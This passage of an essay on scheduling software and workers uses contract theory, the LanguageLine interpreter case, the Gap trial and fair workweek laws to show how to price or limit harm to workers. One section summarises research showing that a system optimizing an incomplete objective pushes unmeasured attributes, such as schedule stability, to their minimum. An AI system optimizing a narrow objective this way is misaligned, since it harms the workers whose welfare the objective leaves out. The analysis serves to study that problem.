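Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work she drops for each extra unit of measured work. If $B_1$ is 10 dollars, $B_2$ is 8 dollars, and she drops half a unit, the best bonus is 6 dollars. If $B_2$ is 20 dollars instead, the best bonus is zero, even though the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

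The result depends on the tasks competing for the worker's attention. If doing one makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work without a bonus because they get some pleasure from it. Their strongest result is that a fixed wage is best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. This requires that she can shift effort freely between tasks and that the job is worthless if she neglects the unmeasured part.

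Interpreting fits these conditions fairly well. Interpreters who take time to recover spend less time on the phone, and an inaccurate translation of a diagnosis may be worse than none. The firm also has a strong incentive to measure phone time. In the contracts that CWA obtained, public clients paid an average of 84 cents a minute for audio calls, while the interpreters surveyed earned about 20 dollars an hour. An idle minute therefore costs the company about 34 cents in wages and brings in no revenue. In the 2025 survey, 83% of respondents said that adherence policies hurt their ability to interpret well at least some of the time. Still, one respondent described constant monitoring and penalties for mistakes, so LanguageLine does measure quality to some extent. This weakens the case for dropping adherence scores altogether.

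The same model contains the best argument that firms already pay for the harm they cause. Workers in the model accept a job only if the pay makes up for the effort and the risk to their income, so an employer who makes the job worse has to raise the wage. In the on-call example, a worker who could get guaranteed shifts elsewhere would want 170 dollars per shift instead of 80. On-call work would then cost the shop 170 dollars a day, compared with 160 for guaranteed shifts, so the shop would stop using it.

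For that to happen, workers have to know what their schedules will be like and have other jobs they could take. Sara Ramirez joined LanguageLine in 2020, five years before the new software changed her schedule, as she recounts in Truthout's *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (2026). She could not have bargained over the change when she took the job. Even where wages do adjust, the shop's software will still choose on-call shifts if it uses an old wage figure, or if higher pay for future recruits comes from a different budget.

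### Optimizing an incomplete objective

A store manager may keep a father off the shift that clashes with school pickup, even though no bonus depends on it. Scheduling software won't do this unless someone builds it in. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares people who design AI systems with people who write contracts, since neither can fully specify what they want. A human employee can fill some of the gaps with common sense.

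*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a system optimizes such an incomplete objective without stopping. In its model, a person (the principal) values $L$ attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Because of a constraint, past some point the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise something in the objective, so it would not yet have settled.

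Reaching that minimum is only sometimes a disaster, and a two-attribute version of their example shows when. Let $m$ be the firm's savings and $r$ the stability of workers' schedules, neither of which can fall below zero. Suppose the principal values $m + r$, the constraint is $m^2 + r^2 \le 100$, and the software maximizes $m$ alone.

| Savings $m$ | Stability $r$ | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
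| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the early steps, savings rise from 2.8 to 6 while stability falls by only 1.6, so the total rises. In the last step, savings rise by just 0.4 and stability falls by 2.8. A firm that judged the software on its first few weeks could easily approve it and then let it run far past the best point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives general conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective leaves the principal worse off than at the start. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse overall, and at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall very low.

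Workplaces meet these conditions only in part. Savings and stability may not conflict at first. In the Italian supermarket study, the model's schedules covered more demand than the managers' and also broke fewer rules, because the managers' schedules left so much room for improvement on both. Laws on hours and rest limit how far some attributes can fall, but most of the United States has no legal minimum for notice, and a part-timer's weekly hours can fall to zero. Firms also rarely optimize fully, because they give the software a time limit and managers edit the result. Faster software and fewer edits bring the firm closer to the bottom row of the table.

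A more serious gap is that both theories describe only losses to the party who sets the objective. They apply to accurate interpreting, which LanguageLine presumably cares about, but they give the firm no reason to care about an interpreter's unpaid sitter. The mathematics still works if $U$, which represents the principal's values, also includes the workers' welfare, but then the losses fall on workers, who can't change the objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* defines a misaligned AI by reference to "the true welfare of relevant humans". If workers count as relevant, software can do exactly what the firm wants and still be misaligned.

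Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two remedies. The principal avoids the loss if the system holds the missing attributes constant. The principal can also gain by revising the objective at regular intervals, provided the system wastes nothing, the objective contains whatever the principal currently cares about most, and conditions don't change too far between revisions. An annual review would be slow for software that changes workers' schedules in the middle of a shift. Revising the objective also doesn't help workers if the people revising it consider only savings.

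### LanguageLine before and after the new software

LanguageLine is unusual because outsiders can compare its schedules before and after a change of software. Few case studies have documented how such tools reduce workers' pay, according to Huo, and Schneider called the before-and-after comparison "super powerful". Until 2025, Ramirez had a break in the middle of her five-hour shift and emailed or phoned her supervisor about problems. After the company adopted software from NiCE, her break times changed, seemingly at random, and whole shifts disappeared at short notice, she told Truthout. LanguageLine said it used NiCE "to forecast volume and determine schedules", and that the software also monitors events such as bad weather and travel disruption.

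LanguageLine blames the lost hours on low call volumes. It also told Huo about "headwinds facing our entire industry", including new government policies. In April 2025 its parent company, Teleperformance (2025), told investors that a volatile business environment had affected LanguageLine's growth, and in November TP (2025), as the group is now called, described conditions for interpreting as "highly challenging". So the group was giving investors a similar explanation before the press began asking questions.

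But lower demand explains the fall in total hours better than it explains how the company distributed the cuts. With a fifth less work, a firm could give each full-time interpreter four whole days instead of five. It could also ask for volunteers to take unpaid time off before imposing cuts, which CWA says LanguageLine did not do. Scattered gaps and same-day cancellations let a firm match staffing to call volume much more closely, at the workers' expense. Interpreters told Huo that the company had cut their hours before, but their schedules became more fragmented in 2025. LanguageLine acknowledged that schedules had been "more unpredictable than normal".

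TP later told investors that LanguageLine had sustained its profitability in 2025 "thanks to efficiency measures". TP did not name the measures in that summary, so the phrase doesn't prove that cuts to interpreters' hours protected the profit. It does show that management was pursuing efficiency in the same year it changed the software, so the two are hard to separate.

### Software or policy?

To separate them, let $H$ be the harm to workers under a given policy and a given kind of scheduler. If demand stays the same, the change in harm splits into two parts:

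$$H(\text{new},\text{software}) - H(\text{old},\text{people}) = \underbrace{H(\text{new},\text{people}) - H(\text{old},\text{people})}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{H(\text{new},\text{software}) - H(\text{new},\text{people})}_{\text{delegation}}$$

The missing quantity is $H(\text{new},\text{people})$, the harm human schedulers would have caused following the new policy. Nobody observed it at LanguageLine, and demand changed.

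History suggests that there would have been some harm even without the software. The court in the Tilly's case compared on-call shifts with a practice from the 1940s, when foremen had people turn up at the workplace without any guarantee of work. Both gave the employer a daily pool of willing workers without offering them steady hours, according to McGuireWoods' *Calif. Employees Can Dial for Dollars Under Employers' On-Call Scheduling Policies*. LanguageLine's unpaid time off and its ban on interpreting for competitors are company rules that would also do harm under any scheduler. A Cornell University professor who has studied unionized call centres told Huo that unions there tend to bargain over scheduling and protect workers from the financial effects. If similar software does less harm where workers have a contract, much of the harm must come from what the firm is free to do with it.

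Studies of roll-outs could in principle isolate the effect of delegation. In *When Does the Devil Make Work?* (2014), Tan and Netessine used the introduction of scheduling software at a restaurant chain to study how servers respond to workload (the number of tables or diners each handles at once). Busy restaurants have more diners and more staff, which makes it hard to tell how workload affects sales. The software changed staffing for reasons unrelated to that day's diners, which helped isolate the effect of workload.

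Tan and Netessine found that when workloads were light, servers with more tables put more effort into selling, and meals took longer. Above a certain workload, servers sold less and worked faster. The chain had not reached that point, and Tan and Netessine estimated that lower staffing could raise sales by 3% and cut labour costs by 17%.

Those two figures are estimates of what the chain could gain by cutting staff, not results of the software roll-out. They also leave out most of what matters to the servers. If wages stay the same, a 17% cut in labour costs means 17% fewer paid hours for the servers as a group. Those who remain might earn more per hour, because sales per paid hour would rise by about 24%, and tips would rise with them if diners tip a fixed share of the bill. They might also go home more tired. The study measured performance by sales and meal duration, so it cannot show whether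 either would happen. It suggests that handing scheduling to software changed how hard people worked, although the chain may have changed its staffing targets at the same time.

There is good reason to expect delegation to add some harm of its own, because software makes schedules much quicker to change. A supermarket manager who needs six hours to write a week's rota will not rewrite it on Wednesday to save one hour of wages on Thursday, so workers get some stability that nobody decided to give them. Software can redo the rota in minutes, which makes even tiny savings worth taking. If the firm's policy is to follow demand as closely as possible, human schedulers carry it out badly, and workers benefit. The fragmented days at LanguageLine fit this explanation, but the case has no comparison group to confirm it.

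Delegating to software can also reduce harm. A firm that instructs software to keep schedules stable will probably get more stability than it would from busy managers, for the same reason that the supermarket model broke no rules. The firm could measure the difference by having managers schedule some teams and software schedule others, under the same budget and rules, then using its existing scheduling records to compare how many gaps and late cancellations workers get.

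## Putting a price on the harm

A firm that wants stable schedules from its software has to specify how much stability is worth. One way is to attach a price to each event that harms workers, such as a cancelled shift or a same-day extension, and add the total to the objective:

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_{e}\sum_{s} w_e\, h_s\, x_{es} \;+\; \sum_{k} p_k\, n_k(x)$$

Here $n_k(x)$ is the number of events of type $k$ in schedule $x$, and $p_k$ is the price of each one. The penalty for cancelled shifts worked the same way, with only one type of event.

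Any of these prices can change the schedule, but only some are paid to workers. The others exist only inside the software.

### A payment for each uncalled shift

The shop in the on-call example spends 160 dollars a day on two guaranteed shifts, or an average of 80 if it puts both workers on call. Each worker loses 90 dollars whenever the shop doesn't call her in. Suppose the shop must now pay her $q$ dollars on those days, which are half of all days. On-call shifts then cost the shop a daily average of

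$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 80 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times q \;=\; 80 + q.$$

| Payment per uncalled shift | Daily cost of on-call shifts | Cheaper for the shop | Worker's loss on an uncalled day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | On call | 90 |
| 40 | 120 | On call | 50 |
| 79 | 159 | On call | 11 |
| 81 | 161 | Guaranteed shifts | None, since she works |

A payment of 40 dollars helps the workers but doesn't change the schedule, because the shop guarantees the shifts only if the payment exceeds 80 dollars. Not counting the payment, on-call shifts save the shop 10,000 dollars over 250 days and cost the two workers 12,500, for a combined loss of 2,500 dollars. The payment doesn't change the combined loss because it only moves money from the shop to the workers.

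Whoever sets the payment only needs to match it to the worker's loss and doesn't need to know that threshold. A payment of 90 dollars makes the shop switch to guaranteed shifts. Without the childcare subsidy, the loss is 60 dollars, and a payment of 60 brings the cost of on-call shifts to 140 dollars a day. The shop then keeps using them and saves 20 dollars a day, which it couldn't do under a ban on on-call shifts, and the workers are no worse off than with guaranteed shifts.

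An internal charge of 90 dollars would also lead the software to guarantee the shifts. With an internal charge of 40 dollars, it would choose on-call shifts, and each uncalled worker would lose the full 90. A firm can also combine a payment with an internal charge, by paying each uncalled worker 40 dollars and adding a 50-dollar charge in the software.

### Losses the firm already bears

The easiest part of the price to defend in a budget meeting is money the firm is already losing. In *Call to Duty*, Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou (2021) measured one such loss using 1,444,044 transactions from 25 restaurants in a US casual dining chain, which they could match to servers' schedules.

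Managers posted schedules a week ahead. They later added shifts, mostly with two days' notice, and sometimes asked servers to extend their shifts the same day. According to Yu's account in Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*, the added shifts averaged six hours and the same-day extensions averaged two and a half. Hourly pay was the same for all of these hours.

Managers tend to extend shifts when business is good, so simply comparing checks would mislead. The researchers adjusted for each server's usual sales, party size, the time and the number of tables, and used instrumental variables to account for demand that managers could foresee. Checks were 4.4% smaller during same-day extensions, apparently because servers put less effort into suggesting extra or more expensive dishes. Shifts added with a few days' notice had no overall effect on check size.

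To use this result in the objective, the firm has to convert it into dollars. Suppose a server sells 150 dollars of food and drink an hour, and the restaurant keeps 70 cents of each dollar after paying for ingredients. A typical extension then costs it

$$0.044 \times 150 \times 2.5 \times 0.70 = 11.55 \text{ dollars}.$$

The software should charge at least that much for an extension. Kamalahmadi and his co-authors built a scheduling model that includes the loss. In their case study, it produced schedules with more notice and raised expected profit by up to 1%. That gain matters in a low-margin business, but 12 dollars would cover only a small part of an evening's childcare.

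The study also found no immediate effect of cancelled hours on sales, either by the server who lost them or by her colleagues. A price based only on lost sales would therefore discourage extensions but leave cancellations free, even though a cancellation takes away a worker's pay and may cause people to quit.

*The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (Lu, Du and Peng, 2022) examines consistency, which differs from advance notice because a cashier can know three weeks ahead that she will work mornings one week and nights the next. The study measured items scanned per second across more than 1.2 million shopping baskets handled by 126 cashiers at a local grocer. Consistent hours of the day raised cashiers' speed by 0.95% on average, and consistent days of the week by 1.63%. For cashiers hired during the study, the gains were 3.39% and 7.93%.

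At $18 an hour, a 1.63% gain is worth about 29 cents an hour and a 7.93% gain about $1.43. The store benefits only when customers are waiting. The differences between workers may be more useful than the averages. Irregular schedules slow new hires most, but Lu and colleagues point out that managers often reward long service with the steadiest schedules. A firm could put a higher price on disrupting new hires' schedules, although this would shift some of the disruption onto people with longer service.

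### The Gap experiment

Both studies rely on statistical adjustments to separate the effect of schedules from other factors. The trial at Gap used random assignment, and the researchers also asked workers about their health. It ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago, with 19 treatment stores and nine controls. The researchers assigned 25 of the stores at random. The other three had helped to develop the programme and stayed in the treatment group, which weakens the comparison slightly.

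Managers in the treatment stores agreed to make five changes together, as Williams and colleagues describe:

- Workers could swap shifts through an app, and managers could use it to offer extra shifts.
- Each store reduced the number of different start and end times.
- Individual workers got more regular days and hours.
- A core group of part-timers got a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week.
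- Stores that seemed understaffed at certain times got extra staff for those times.

Gap's software kept producing schedules as before, and managers overrode it when they needed to. Because the stores made all the changes together, the trial can't show which of them worked.

From October 2015, Gap required all its US stores, including the controls, to publish schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts. The trial therefore measured what the five changes added to schedules that already met two of the main demands of fair workweek campaigners. It can't be used to estimate the value of advance notice or of ending on-call shifts.

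Schedules became only a little steadier under the programme, with workers' actual hours differing from the published schedule in 41% of shifts, compared with 46% otherwise. Even so, Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Doing Well by Doing Good* that productivity rose by 5.1%, with sales up 3.3% and labour down 1.8%.

The team's 2018 report put the gain in median sales at 7%, after adjusting for differences in customer traffic. The 2022 estimates are "intent-to-treat", meaning they compare stores by the group they were assigned to, even if managers did not carry out the whole programme. Two treatment stores, for example, never introduced the guaranteed hours. These differences in method probably explain much of the gap between 7% and 3.3%, and the lower figure is safer for a firm's planning. Both analyses put the productivity gain at about 5%.

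Some of the sales gain may have come from extra staff. Thirteen treatment stores received additional hours, which Gap funded centrally so that they didn't count against the stores' own budgets. The hours cost about $31,200, or $2,400 per store, a small amount compared with the 2018 estimate of $4,363 in extra weekly sales per treatment store. But Gap added staff where analysis suggested they would raise sales, so a store that steadied its schedules without extra staff might gain less.

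The fall in labour costs was also partly a loss to workers. In the second quarter of 2016, when the programme was at its peak, workers in treatment stores averaged 18.3 hours a week, compared with 19.9 in control stores. About half of part-timers in both groups wanted more hours. Some of the reduction was voluntary, since people who used the app tended to give up more hours than they picked up. The 77 workers with guaranteed hours rose from about 21 hours a week to 26, and early analyses found no sign that this took hours from their colleagues.

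The clearest gain for workers was in sleep. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report*, found that the programme raised sleep quality ratings among workers in treatment stores by 6% to 8%, or about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. The evidence on stress, physical symptoms and money trouble was mixed, and the programme had no clear effect on work-family conflict or food insecurity. Only 48% of workers responded to the surveys. With seven independent outcomes, a result this strong would appear by chance fairly often, but a later study of Seattle's scheduling law also found better sleep.

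The productivity gain, about 6.20 dollars in sales per hour of labour, gives a rough ceiling on what a firm should pay for steadier schedules out of self-interest. If a retailer keeps 35 cents of each sales dollar after paying for the goods, that ceiling is about 2.17 dollars per hour of labour. When the trial ended, Gap cut its notice period for schedules from two weeks to ten days, except in stores covered by San Francisco's scheduling law.

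### Estimating the worker's loss

A firm can estimate part of the price from payroll records and worker surveys, and it can also learn from which schedule changes people accept. On Gap's app, colleagues took 72% of the shifts that workers posted at least a week ahead, half of those posted one to three days ahead, and 30% of those posted less than a day ahead. These shifts paid the normal wage. If the firm raised the pay for late shifts until someone volunteered, it would learn roughly what short notice costs.

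This approach can also save money, because people's losses differ. A student who can study at home might accept 40 dollars for an on-call shift that ends without a call, while a mother who has booked a sitter needs 90. If the software gives on-call shifts only to volunteers, the shop gets its flexibility cheaply and nobody has to accept a loss.

The lowest price a worker will accept can be a poor measure of harm. Before the Gap trial, 51% of surveyed workers reported at least moderate food insecurity in the previous month. A worker who is short of food may accept 20 dollars to work after four hours' sleep because she needs the money. A firm should therefore compare volunteers' prices with survey evidence on their health and sleep before relying on those prices.

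### Prices set by law

Ten US jurisdictions have passed fair workweek laws. *Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) describes a common template, which applies to large retail and restaurant chains. Employers must give at least two weeks' notice of schedules and pay extra for late changes and on-call work. The laws also regulate "clopenings" (a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning) and require employers to offer new hours to existing part-timers before hiring more.

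Seattle's ordinance took effect on July 1, 2017 (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021, *Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance*). It covers hourly workers at retail and food service companies with at least 500 employees worldwide. Employers owe extra pay when two shifts are less than ten hours apart. They generally owe half the worker's normal pay for hours they cut after the deadline and for on-call shifts they don't use.

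Half pay is the 40-dollar payment from the on-call example. The shop's threshold in that example is the full pay for a shift, and it stays there however often the shop calls people in. If $\pi$ is the chance that it needs the workers, on-call shifts are cheaper when

$$160\,\pi + 2q\,(1-\pi) \;<\; 160, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q < 80.$$

Half pay can still change the schedule if a worker who comes in on a quiet day has useful work to do. If she can do 45 dollars' worth of stocktaking, the threshold falls to 35. Otherwise, a half-pay rule compensates workers for part of their loss but leaves the on-call shifts in place.

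New York City requires only 72 hours' notice for retail workers, though its law for fast-food workers is much stronger. Arkansas, Georgia, Iowa and Tennessee prohibit their cities from passing such laws, according to Brookings.

### What the laws changed

The most detailed evidence on workers' health comes from Seattle. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, surveyed workers before the law took effect and in each of the next two years. They compared 754 covered workers in Seattle at the start, and smaller samples later, with thousands of people at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Seattle. Late changes without extra pay, for example, fell by 19 percentage points in Seattle and by 6 elsewhere, so the estimated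 effect is

$$(-19) - (-6) = -13 \text{ points}.$$

Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez later used the same approach for Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia, with 87,123 respondents at 217 companies.

| Effect of the law, in percentage points | Seattle, second year | Average of five places |
|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | +11 | +13 |
| Clopenings | −6, uncertain | −8 |
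| Late changes to shifts | −13, unpaid changes only | −7, paid or unpaid |
| On-call shifts | −7, uncertain | −1, no clear effect |
| Cancelled shifts | −3, unpaid only, no clear effect | −3, no clear effect |

The laws clearly increased notice. But after two years, more than 40% of covered workers in Seattle still got less than two weeks' notice, so many employers were not complying. The effect on notice also varied by city, from 5 points in Philadelphia to 25 in New York, which had the largest enforcement settlements. The results for late changes are less certain, because the effect disappeared when Schneider and colleagues used a different statistical method.

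On-call and cancelled shifts barely changed across the five places, although the laws put a price on both. The price may have been too low, as in the example. Employers may also have avoided paying it. Schneider and colleagues cite research showing that managers were confused about when they owed extra pay and that some employers exploited the ambiguity. Their survey covered whether a shift was cancelled but not whether the worker was paid for it, so it can't separate these explanations. Workers get some compensation if the price was too low, but nothing if employers avoided paying it.

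Seattle's law also raised the share of workers who reported good or very good sleep by 11 percentage points and the share who reported being happy by 7. It cut the share with at least one material hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills, by 10 points. It had no clear effect on psychological distress, although the earlier Shift Project surveys had strongly linked distress to cancelled and on-call shifts. This is a reason not to use those survey results to put a price on distress.

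The law may not have caused all of these gains. The researchers had no data on trends before 2017, and any other improvement specific to Seattle would look like an effect of the law. CLEAR's *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, a US Labor Department evidence review, classes the study as nonexperimental. The estimated effects were also smaller when the researchers compared Seattle workers with workers just outside the city. The researchers suggest that the law may have improved schedules there too, but the estimates would also be smaller if the law's true effect were smaller.

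Harknett and colleagues also estimate that removing all six kinds of unpredictability they measured would raise the share of workers with good sleep from 31% to 80%. A firm should not set a price from that figure, because the law reduced the average number of kinds by only 0.5, and the estimate extrapolates from that to a reduction of 3.

Smaller studies of other laws, reviewed by Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, have had mixed results. In Emeryville, California, researchers sent daily text-message surveys to 78 working parents and found that schedules became steadier. In Oregon, another team interviewed 98 workers and concluded that the law was broadly ineffective. A survey of 1,800 workers in and around Chicago, Seattle and New York found that covered workers were more likely than other workers to get extra pay for clopenings and late changes. There were no data from before the laws, so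 the two groups may already have differed.

### Do workers lose hours or flexibility?

Employers object that these laws make it expensive to offer extra work at short notice, and many workers want that work. In a survey of Seattle retail and food service workers that Brookings cites, 33% wanted more hours. The restaurant study adds some support, because when the strongest sellers took on extra shifts with a few days' notice, their checks were 4.3% larger than usual, perhaps because they welcomed the income. The weakest sellers' checks, however, were 1.9% smaller.

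Yu concludes that lawmakers could reduce the notice requirement from two weeks to a few days, which follows if the aim is to protect sales. But the study didn't measure sleep, childcare or distress, and in Schneider and Harknett's earlier survey, the first week of notice seemed to matter most for distress. Together, the two results support reducing notice to a week more than reducing it to two days.

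The five-place study found that weekly hours fell by 0.37 from an average of about 33.6, a change that could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 1.8 hours to a gain of about 1.0, so a large loss is unlikely, but a loss of one hour a week is still possible. At 18 dollars an hour, that would cost a worker 936 dollars a year. Wages and benefits did not fall. The rule about offering hours to existing staff had no visible benefit, since average hours did not rise.

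Studies in New York and Oregon found that the laws had no overall effect on employment, and scheduling records from three employers in other cities showed no fall in hours or hiring. Aaron Yelowitz, an economist at the University of Kentucky, reported that four of the laws increased involuntary part-time work, but according to Schneider and colleagues, his data did not clearly identify which workers the laws covered. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the laws did not cause large losses of work, though some studies may have found no effect only because employers ignored the law.

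The price can also depend on whether workers want the change. The firm could set a high price on a cancelled shift, a lower one on an added shift, and none on a swap that two workers choose. This would answer much of the objection about flexibility, but the firm would need to know whether a worker really agreed.

### Pricing a dismissal

A dismissal needs a much higher price than a cancelled shift. For someone who earned 40,000 dollars a year, the 25% long-term loss in the Pennsylvania study would be 10,000 dollars a year. With Krolikowski's estimate of 5%, which uses a broader comparison group, the loss would be 2,000 dollars a year.

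Severance pay is the most direct payment for this harm. US federal law does not generally require it, so the amount usually depends on a contract or company policy. Two weeks' pay per year of service would give a six-year employee about $9,200. That covers less than one year of the larger loss, or more than four years of the smaller one. Severance rises with length of service, so software that minimizes the cost of a layoff will tend to select newer employees. This may protect the people with most to lose, but the firm should choose that effect deliberately.

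Employers also pay for dismissals through experience-rated unemployment insurance, which raises an employer's contribution rate when its former workers claim benefits. US states use several formulas. A common one divides the benefits charged to the employer over several years by its taxable payroll for the same period.

Suppose a firm has a taxable payroll of 1 million dollars a year and its former workers draw 60,000 dollars in benefits after a layoff. Using three years of payroll, its contribution rate rises by

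$$\frac{60{,}000}{3 \times 1{,}000{,}000} = 2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The firm then pays an extra 20,000 dollars a year for three years, which repays the full 60,000. But states cap the rate. If the cap is 6% and the firm already pays 5%, its rate can rise by only one point, so it repays half. A firm already at the cap pays nothing extra for further dismissals, even though frequent layoffs may have brought it there.

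The charge also covers only the cost to the insurance fund, not the earnings workers lose after benefits end. A firm can reduce the charge by contesting former workers' claims as well as by dismissing fewer people.

These prices matter most when a firm expects business to recover soon. If the worker with six years' service draws 6,000 dollars in benefits and the firm repays all of it, dismissing her costs the firm about 15,200 dollars including severance, or about four and a half months of her wages. Keeping her through a three-month slump would be cheaper, before counting the cost of hiring and training a replacement. If the firm doesn't expect to need her job again, the same price will hardly affect its decision.

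### When a price fails

A price can be too low from the start or become too low over time. If the shop's shift pay rises from 80 to 100 dollars, the payment needed to end on-call shifts rises to 100. A payment fixed at 85 dollars would work before the raise but not after. Setting the price as a share of wages avoids this problem, but the share still has to be large enough.

A worker's consent can also reduce what the employer pays. Fair workweek laws generally waive predictability pay when the worker asks for the change, and Oregon lets employers keep a voluntary standby list of people willing to work extra hours without predictability pay. These exemptions are reasonable for workers who want flexibility, but they also give managers a financial reason to record changes as voluntary. A worker who fears getting fewer hours next month may agree to call the change voluntary.

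If a share $c$ of uncalled shifts is recorded as voluntary, the average payment falls from $q$ to $(1-c)\,q$. If $q$ is 90 dollars and $c$ is 20%, the average is 72 dollars, so the shop goes back to on-call shifts. The firm can check for this by comparing how often managers record changes as voluntary, and by asking workers in the anonymous survey whether they felt free to refuse.

Some harms also should not be priced, because money does not repair them. Predictability pay can cover a babysitter's fee, but it can't restore the sleep a worker needs to drive home safely. Extra pay for closing one night and opening the next morning may attract the people who most need money, including those who are already exhausted. Paying a parent for a disrupted schedule does not undo a child's asthma attack. The firm should first rule out schedules that create a serious risk of such harms, and use prices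 only to choose among the rest.

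## Setting limits the software may not cross

If a harm is only a penalty in the objective, the software will still choose schedules that cause it when the saving is large enough. Where the danger is a worker falling asleep on the drive home, the firm needs a fixed limit instead.

### When a limit works better than a price

Limits suit harms that rise steeply past a known point. Suppose a worker with ten hours between shifts loses sleep that she values at 20 dollars. With eight hours, which must cover travel both ways, a meal and sleep, the expected harm is 500 dollars because she may make a serious mistake. If the software counts every short rest as a 50-dollar cost, it will avoid a ten-hour rest that would save 40 dollars, even though the harm is only 20, and schedule an eight-hour rest that saves 60, even though the expected harm is 500. The firm could set a different price for each length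 of rest, but it would have to know the harm at every length. To set a nine-hour minimum, it only needs to know that the harm rises sharply somewhere near nine hours.

Some rules that look like limits only set a price for crossing them. Seven of the fair workweek laws that Lynn and colleagues compare set a minimum rest between shifts on consecutive days, including nine hours in Philadelphia and 11 in New York City. An employer that gives less rest owes $40 in Philadelphia and $100 in New York. Suppose the only rested worker who could open a shop is already on overtime, so using her for eight hours costs $72 more than using the person who closed the night before. After the penalty, scheduling the tired worker would save the shop $32 in Philadelphia but cost it an extra $28 in New York.

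A penalty like this also fails when workers most need it. In the week before Christmas, staff are most tired and few rested colleagues are available, so cutting someone's rest short saves the shop the most.

Limits have drawbacks too. A rule requiring 11 hours between shifts does nothing to make the software schedule 12. It also stops a student who lives next door from closing one night and opening the next morning for extra pay, even if she would be glad to. When a short rest is merely unpleasant, putting a price on it works better than banning it.

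### What a limit costs

The shadow price of a limit is what the firm would save by loosening it by one unit. Suppose a bakery needs 40 hours of night work a week. Its two night bakers earn 20 dollars an hour, and agency staff cost 32. To protect the bakers' sleep, the bakery caps each baker's night work at $b$ hours and fills the rest with agency staff. For any cap up to 20 hours, the weekly cost is

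$$20 \times 2b \;+\; 32\,(40 - 2b) \;=\; 1280 - 24b.$$

| Cap per baker (hours) | Weekly cost | Saving from one more hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 992 | 24 |
| 16 | 896 | 24 |
| 20 | 800 | 0 |
| 24 | 800 | 0 |

At a cap of 16 hours, the shadow price is 24 dollars a week. Raising the cap by an hour moves one hour of work to each baker and saves the bakery 12 dollars per baker. The bakery can compare that saving with the compensation a baker would want for an extra night hour. The cap is worth keeping if that amount is 15 dollars, but if it is 5, the bakery could loosen the cap and share the saving with the bakers. At a cap of 24 hours, the shadow price is zero, so the bakery could tighten the cap to 20 without spending more.

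This comparison leaves out the agency staff, who also lose sleep. The cap reduces total harm only if spreading night work over more people does less damage than concentrating it on two.

A charge on each night hour a baker works could not produce the 16-hour schedule, because the bakery would give the bakers all 40 hours if the charge were below 12 dollars and none if it were above 12.

Shadow prices are less useful when the software assigns whole shifts. If every night shift lasts eight hours, raising the cap from 16 hours to 17 saves nothing, but raising it to 24 lets one baker take the fifth shift and saves 96 dollars. In that case, the firm should run the software with the old limit and the new one and compare the costs. It should also put an estimate of the harm beside the result, because a manager who sees a saving of 96 dollars and no figure for lost sleep will tend to loosen the cap.

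Some useful limits may have little effect on a firm's operations. Rodrigues, Furlan and colleagues (2025), in *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores*, analysed 7,149 rosters that Brazilian airline crews worked in 2023. They estimate that three weekly caps, including 44 hours on duty and 15 flights, would significantly reduce the highest fatigue scores with minimal effect on the airlines' ability to staff their flights. Several of the researchers belong to aircrew associations, which have an interest in tighter limits, though the team declared no conflict. At the time, Brazil's aviation regulator was proposing to raise several of its limits considerably.

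### How a fatigue model scores a schedule

Employers and regulators have developed more advanced limits for fatigue than for other harms to workers. A cap on hours treats an eight-hour shift that starts at 9 a.m. the same as one that starts at 11 p.m. A biomathematical fatigue model instead uses the time of day and a worker's opportunities to sleep to estimate how alert she will be at each point in a schedule.

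Almost all the commercial models for airlines derive from a "two-process" model of sleep from the 1980s, according to the British pilots' union BALPA. The airline enters a roster as a series of duties, and the software typically estimates when the pilot will sleep between them. *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)* describes the version inside the Boeing Alertness Monitor, which advises airlines on crew rosters. That version adds together two components, one that falls while a person is awake and recovers during sleep, and one for the body clock. It also allows for grogginess just after waking.

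A simplified version, with round numbers chosen for illustration, is

$$\text{alertness} \;=\; \underbrace{2 + 12 \times 2^{-h/20}}_{\text{sleep}} \;+\; \underbrace{2.5 \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (t-17)}{24}\right)}_{\text{body clock}}$$

where $h$ is the number of hours since waking and $t$ is the time on a 24-hour clock. The body clock adds most at 5 p.m. and subtracts most at 5 a.m.

| Worker | Sleep | Body clock | Alertness |
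|---|---|---|---|
| Woke at 7 a.m., now 5 p.m. | 10.5 | +2.5 | 13.0 |
| Woke at 7 a.m., now 5 a.m. the next day | 7.6 | −2.5 | 5.1 |
| Woke at 9 p.m., now 5 a.m. | 11.1 | −2.5 | 8.6 |

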